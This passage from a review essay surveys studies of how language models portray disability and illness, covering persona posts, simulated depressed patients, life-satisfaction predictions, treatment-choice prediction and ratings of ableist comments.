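The posts the models wrote as "a person" avoid these problems, because they came from the same models and nearly the same instructions. Almost all of them were also positive, describing hikes, avocado toast and perfect sunsets, so the cheerfulness is not specific to disability. When the persona was disabled, all three models used a smaller share of words associated with joy and a larger share associated with sadness. The models also wrote less about careers and entertainment for disabled personas.

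### Low ratings and cheerful posts

The survey and the posts contradict each other less than they seem to, because in both, the models portrayed generic people as implausibly happy, and specifying a disability made the portrayal less positive.

The drop is easier to see in the survey because a rating can fall from 7 to 4, while the program counted a post as positive if it scored above 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. A post could therefore become much sadder and still count as positive. Gemma 3 did not write any of the posts, but a model could easily do what people do and write an upbeat introduction for a person whose life it would rate at 4 out of 10.

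The two studies also used different comparisons. A rating of 4.3 looks low compared with the general public's average. If the Reddit users had rated their own lives, 4.3 might have looked about right, or even high, compared with their ratings. The posts might also have seemed less rosy compared with the answers of the spinal injury survivors, most of whom were glad to be alive.

Bombieri and colleagues suggest that post-training makes the posts too cheerful, because developers discourage negative text that might offend someone. This is plausible and would explain why the generic people were so happy in both studies. But the researchers did not test the same models before post-training, so they couldn't isolate its effect. Post-training also doesn't make models positive about disability in every task, since Gemma 3 still gave its disabled personas a low average.

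Perhaps the models were reproducing two different stories that outsiders tell about disability. A charity appeal may describe it as a hardship, while a newspaper feature about a blind marathon runner describes a triumph. A survey about income and employment might lead a model toward the hardship story, and an instruction to introduce oneself might lead it toward the triumph story. If so, the cheerful posts are no closer to the insiders' view than the low ratings are, and a model could sound more contented than real disabled people without having learned anything from them.

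Neither study tested this explanation. GPT-4o-mini was the only model in both, so some of the contrast may simply be a difference between models.

### Simulated psychiatric patients

Prompts to write as a person with depression help to show whether a model has learned what a condition is like or writes cheerfully about every condition. The models mostly failed this test. In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, an earlier version of the study, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) report that only about 16 of the three models' 180 posts from such prompts showed signs of depression, and no posts from other prompts did. Gemini did best, with signs in about 15 of its 60 posts, so it made some distinction between depression and the other conditions. None of GPT-4o-mini's 60 posts showed any.

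GPT-4o-mini may still be able to describe depression. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) tested it and 16 other models in the role of simulated psychiatric patients, which developers use to train clinicians. A one-line persona prompt stated how severe the patient's depression was. The models then completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a maximum total of 27.

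| Severity stated in the prompt | Usual range of totals | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The models exaggerated every level except severe depression, where there was little room to exaggerate. For the three lower levels, every model gave totals above the usual range in most of its answers. When the researchers told two models only that their daily lives were mildly affected, at least 94% of the totals were still above the range for mild depression. This wording avoided the term "mild depression", which a model might have read as a diagnosis, and clinicians usually look for a total of at least 10 to diagnose depression.

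The models also exaggerated in conversation. Seven of them played patients in simulated clinical interviews, and another model scored the transcripts. It rated almost all the patients with mild to moderately severe depression above their assigned level. The exaggeration was partly due to the scoring model, since five graduate students gave less extreme scores to a sample of the transcripts. But among patients who had been given only a severity level, the students still rated 60% above it, even though the sample included severe patients, who could not score any higher.

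The purpose of the task seems to matter more than whether the model answers in sentences or numbers. Clinical interviewers ask about sleep, appetite and hopelessness, while a social media introduction encourages people to be likable. Writing in sentences does not by itself explain the cheerful posts, and a general habit of reassurance cannot explain both results.

These findings still don't provide the control needed in the disability research. That control would have the same model rate life satisfaction as a person with paraplegia and as a person with depression. *The Average Patient* measured symptoms rather than life satisfaction, and it told the models how severe the symptoms were. A model that exaggerates a patient's insomnia could also misjudge how satisfied that patient is with life.

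The study suggests that models can differ from insiders in a way that human outsiders do not. Real patients with the same total score have different symptoms. One may sleep badly but eat well, while another sleeps soundly but has lost her appetite. The models tended to give every patient nearly every symptom at a middling level. On another questionnaire, about symptoms of trauma after an injury, the researchers compared the models with 39 uninjured students who had been paid to pretend they were injured. For a given total score, these students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students did, while no model did so more than 37% as often.

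In this respect, people who were pretending resembled real patients more closely than the models did. A model may therefore give an average answer that few outsiders or insiders would give, rather than the typical answer of either group. Similarly, three of the models in the survey portrayed every disabled American as a woman under 65.

The models in these studies vary widely in age and size.

| Study | Models | Parameters | Released |
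|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored | 7 billion each | 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Not published | June 2023 versions |
| Bombieri and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | About 47 billion | 2023 |
| Bombieri and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not published | 2024 |
| Bombieri and Rospocher | Gemma 3, OLMo 2 | 27 billion, 32 billion | 2025 |
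| Bombieri and Rospocher | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not published | 2024, 2025 |
| *The Average Patient* | 17 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.2 | 70 billion for Llama 3.3, not published for most | 2024–2026 |

All the models that answered as people with physical disabilities are at least a year old, and most were small or inexpensive when they came out. Newer models may do better, but in the psychiatric study, larger models from the same company did not reliably produce more varied patients, and letting models reason before answering did not solve the problem.

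Giving the models information about a particular person helped more. When the researchers gave five models real people's questionnaire answers as background for an interview, the simulated patients showed half to two-thirds of the variety in those answers. They could also lack symptoms, as real patients do. Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement with long life stories, so a disabled person's life story might also work better than a label.

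## Tests in which language models judge other people's lives from outside

If a man whose brother has just broken his neck asks a chatbot for help, he will probably ask what his brother's life is going to be like, rather than tell the chatbot to pretend to be paralyzed. The model then has to judge the brother's life from outside, as the emergency staff did in the spinal injury survey, and it may answer differently than it would when playing the brother.

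### Predicting life satisfaction from a profile

The largest test of this kind concerns health in general. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used World Values Survey answers to build profiles of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. A profile could list 46 facts, including age, income, marital status, trust in the police and how the person rated their own health. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) predicted each person's satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 without seeing how anyone had answered that question.

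The researchers compared the models with regression, a statistical method that finds how much weight to give each fact. They fitted the regressions to 80% of the sample and tested them on the rest. The regressions' predictions differed from people's actual ratings by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for both GPT-4o mini and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, the least accurate model.

Those errors are large. People's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.28, so someone who guessed the average for everybody would miss by roughly 1.8 points. Gemma did no better, partly because its predictions were about a point too low on average. The two best models improved on that guess by about half as much as the regressions did, though the regressions had the advantage of being fitted to about 51,000 people's ratings.

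All four models correctly predicted lower satisfaction for people in poor health, but they exaggerated the difference. Pataranutaporn and colleagues plot the size of this error without giving a number.

A small part of the exaggeration may come from a difference in rating scales. In the summary statistics of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), people's ratings ran from 1 to 10, while the models used 0 to 10. Stretching the people's scale to match increases every difference between groups by about 11%, so a model that judged the effect of poor health perfectly would still seem to exaggerate it a little.

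### Whether this is the outsiders' error

The models erred in the same direction as the healthy people who imagined life on dialysis. They also gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. Koch made a similar criticism of outsiders, saying that they look at the diagnosis and miss the circumstances. His criticism only partly applies to the models, because they gave too much weight to some circumstances, such as unemployment and education.

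The models' exaggeration of the effect of poor health doesn't show that they were too gloomy about people in poor health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in very good health rate their lives at 8 on average and people in poor health at 6. A model that predicts 8.5 and 6 exaggerates the difference but is right about people in poor health. Claude may have made this kind of error, since its predictions were about 0.3 points too high on average.

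The exaggeration also appears when everything else in the profile stays the same. In real life, people in poor health often have less money and feel less free. The models underestimated how much those things matter, so the errors could partly cancel out for a typical sick person.

Self-rated health is also a poor stand-in for disability. A man who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may call his health very good, and the models would have predicted a high rating for him from a profile that didn't mention the wheelchair. Those who call their health poor probably include many people with pain, exhaustion or depression. Human outsiders tend to overrate life with pain, so if the models' predictions for these people were too low, they would differ from outsiders' judgments. Nobody asked human outsiders to make predictions from the same profiles, so we can't calculate a correction share.

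### Telling a model about its error

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tried to correct Claude's overestimates of life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. They told it that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for the four countries fell and became more accurate, but were still too high. The statement also changed Claude's predictions for countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, including some in Latin America.

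A user might similarly tell a model that outsiders underestimate life with a disability. The African result suggests that this would move the model's estimates in the right direction, but might also move some that were already right. The arthritis recordings led people to raise their value for mild arthritis even though it already matched patients' values.

Another experiment gives a more specific reason to worry. Researchers showed the models fake research papers linking absurd habits to life satisfaction. In one version, the papers claimed that listening to unicorn voices raised it and having a dinosaur companion lowered it. The models then predicted life satisfaction for people with habits the papers had not mentioned, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Predictions from GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the wording moved from unicorn voices toward a dinosaur companion,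 while Claude's showed this pattern only weakly.

A model that generalizes by similarity of wording could misjudge how happy people with disabilities are. Given the information that people with spinal cord injuries are happier than outsiders expect, it may also raise its estimate for people with chronic pain after a spinal cord injury, because the descriptions are so alike, and this would probably make the estimate less accurate.

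All four models were small or inexpensive. Stronger models may make smaller errors, and the next study suggests that size matters.

### Predicting what the public would choose

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They told the model to answer as an adult American. Each story covered a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One follows a folk musician from Knoxville who collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death. They analyzed nearly 30,000 choices by about 2,900 people, weighted to represent American adults.

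Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is possible because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that in an average pair 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference 86% of the time when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be as low as about 65% or as high as 100%. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, did worse.

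In a quarter of the pairs, one of the two stories included a sentence or phrase about good health, such as that the musician was rarely ill. The table shows how strongly this affected choices, scaled so that the estimate for people is 1.

| | Effect of mentioning good health | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 4.69 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned answer | 3.59 | 1.13 |

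GPT-5.4's answers also depended on income somewhat differently from people's. When the model answered immediately, its answers put the value of good health, measured in income, at 3.7 times the value in people's answers. When it reasoned first, the ratio was 4.0.

These ratios would fit the exaggerated effect of poor health in the 64-country study, but they are very uncertain. The estimate for people is smaller than its standard error, so people may have given the health sentences no weight, or more than three times the estimated weight. Abdel Haq and colleagues consider the human responses too noisy for a useful comparison. The health sentences were also easy to miss in a long story, and a person who skims past "seldom ill" may still care a great deal about health.

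The study bears only indirectly on the disability paradox, because its stories didn't vary disability. Its measure of success is also how closely a model's choices match the general public's. Most of the public are outsiders to any particular disability, so a model that perfectly reproduced their choices about paraplegia would reproduce their mistakes too. If those choices rested on outsiders' predictions of misery, the model's correction share would be 0. Such a model might satisfy a health service that wants the public's values, but it shouldn't satisfy the man asking about his brother.

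GPT-5.4 didn't get noticeably better at reproducing people's choices when researchers told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Adding the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes toward matters such as risk, work and a long life didn't noticeably help either. A similar description that said only that someone had a disability might help just as little.

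### Predicting what patients would choose

For people who have been ill, the relevant test is whether a model can predict their choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, using choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, the limits they placed on health, and cost to the patient.

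Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those that real people with a history of cancer had given to similar questions. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted 20 others. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They describe this as comparable to the accuracy of surrogate decision makers, the people who choose treatment for patients who can't choose for themselves.

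When the prompt included only five of a patient's choices, GPT-4's accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. With ten it was 64%, and further examples added little. GPT-4's accuracy therefore seems to have come mainly from the choices in the prompt. This is encouraging for testimony, since ten of a patient's decisions can improve a model's judgments of what she wants, even when those judgments start out little better than chance.

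We don't know whether GPT-4 began with the outsiders' view. To find out, the researchers would have needed healthy people's answers to the same questions to compare with the model's early mistakes. We also don't know how much better any model could do. Real people often contradict themselves, as the life stories showed, so 70% might be close to the limit if the synthetic patients were similarly inconsistent.

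### Judging remarks about disability

A model's view of disability also affects how it judges other people's comments about disability. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments, which demean disabled people or make prejudiced assumptions about them, and 25 that were not ableist. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 nondisabled people and four language models to rate comments for ableism and toxicity. The human raters were told that toxicity meant rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion.

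Both groups of people rated the ableist comments, so we can calculate correction shares. The table gives these shares for the ableism ratings, which ran from 1 to 10.

| | Ableist comments | Other comments | Correction share | Share after subtracting ratings of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
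| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 2.13 | 0.68 |

Llama came closest to disabled people on the first share, but it also gave high ratings to comments that weren't ableist. The last column corrects for this by using the difference between a rater's two averages, which lowers Llama's share to 0.19. Llama distinguished ableist comments from others little better than nondisabled people did. The 25 other comments are too few for a precise correction, but they are a useful control, like depression and pain in tests of quality of life.

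Some of the other comments defended disabled people. One explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled people rated this comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6. Claude may have reacted to the slur and missed the comment's point.

By contrast, all four models rated the ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, although Llama's difference was not statistically significant. The shares were −0.65 for Gemini, 0.25 for GPT-4, 0.46 for Claude and 0.85 for Llama. Disabled people gave similar ratings for ableism and toxicity, whereas the models usually rated a comment as more ableist than toxic. The models may have learned which remarks people call ableist without learning how much those remarks hurt.

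The largest disagreements were often about compliments. Disabled people rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40 for toxicity on average, while Gemini rated it 2.60. A blind person would notice at once that the remark implies blind people dress badly, though a sighted person could easily think it was kind.

Judging which remarks offend disabled people is related to judging how satisfied they are with their lives, but it is a different test. A disabled person can be furious about a patronizing compliment and still rate her life at 8 out of 10. A model could also learn which remarks offend from articles about etiquette, without learning anything about how satisfied disabled people are.

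For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts with disabled people's help and collected answers from three newer models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four people with experience of disability judged the answers, two for each answer, and a fifth settled disagreements. The judges rated 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful. Just over half of the prompts were deliberately provocative, but some ordinary questions also led to harmful answers, such as advice that a blind person touch the hot pan to check whether an egg is cooked.

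Stereotyping was the most common fault, and the judges usually agreed about it. They agreed least on answers to prompts about pity or glorification, where agreement was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). That figure is rough because there were only 33 such answers. The disagreement matters here because pity is closely related to the disability paradox. An answer that calls paralysis a terrible loss might strike one disabled reader as pity and another as the truth. A model's predictions of life satisfaction can be compared with the average of insiders' ratings, but insiders may not agree on one right way to talk about life with a disability.

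### Health-state values and advice to parents

Nobody seems to have published time trade-off or EQ-5D values produced by a language model. In the nearest work, *Utilizing LLMs to Enhance Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, Heijdra Suasnabar used GPT-4o to analyze what 1,977 members of a Dutch celiac disease association had written, to help draft additional items for the EQ-5D. This could bring insiders' concerns into the questionnaire, but someone would still have to decide how much each problem reduces the value of a year of life.

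No one seems to have tested what models tell expectant parents about life with Down syndrome, either. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied a system that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about stereotypes in the system. These stereotypes could come from the training text, the tone of the answers or the design of the interface.

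Down syndrome is a difficult case because the common stereotype is partly flattering. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people describe children with the condition as cheerful, affectionate and friendly, yet hesitate to have them in ordinary classrooms. If a model's answer to expectant parents is that their child would be happy, the answer might reflect either what people with Down syndrome say about themselves in surveys or the stereotype. The parents could learn more by asking about friendships, school and work, where the stereotype is less flattering.

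Wu and colleagues also built a program to flag stereotypes, and it scored 99% on those about Down syndrome. But the test included only 34 stereotypes about the condition. The researchers had started with 30 sentences and used GPT-4 to produce 500 more like them. If most of the test sentences also came from GPT-4, the score shows that the program recognizes variations on the original 30. It may do much worse with stereotypes the researchers didn't think of.

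*Benchmarking large language models for congenital cataract parent counseling* (2026) tested the advice that five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, give to parents of children born with a clouded lens, which can permanently damage sight. Two ophthalmologists graded the answers to 30 questions for accuracy, logic, coherence, safety and accessibility. The grades don't directly measure how an answer portrays growing up with poor sight, so an answer could get full marks for explaining the surgery and the genetics and still leave parents expecting an unhappy child.
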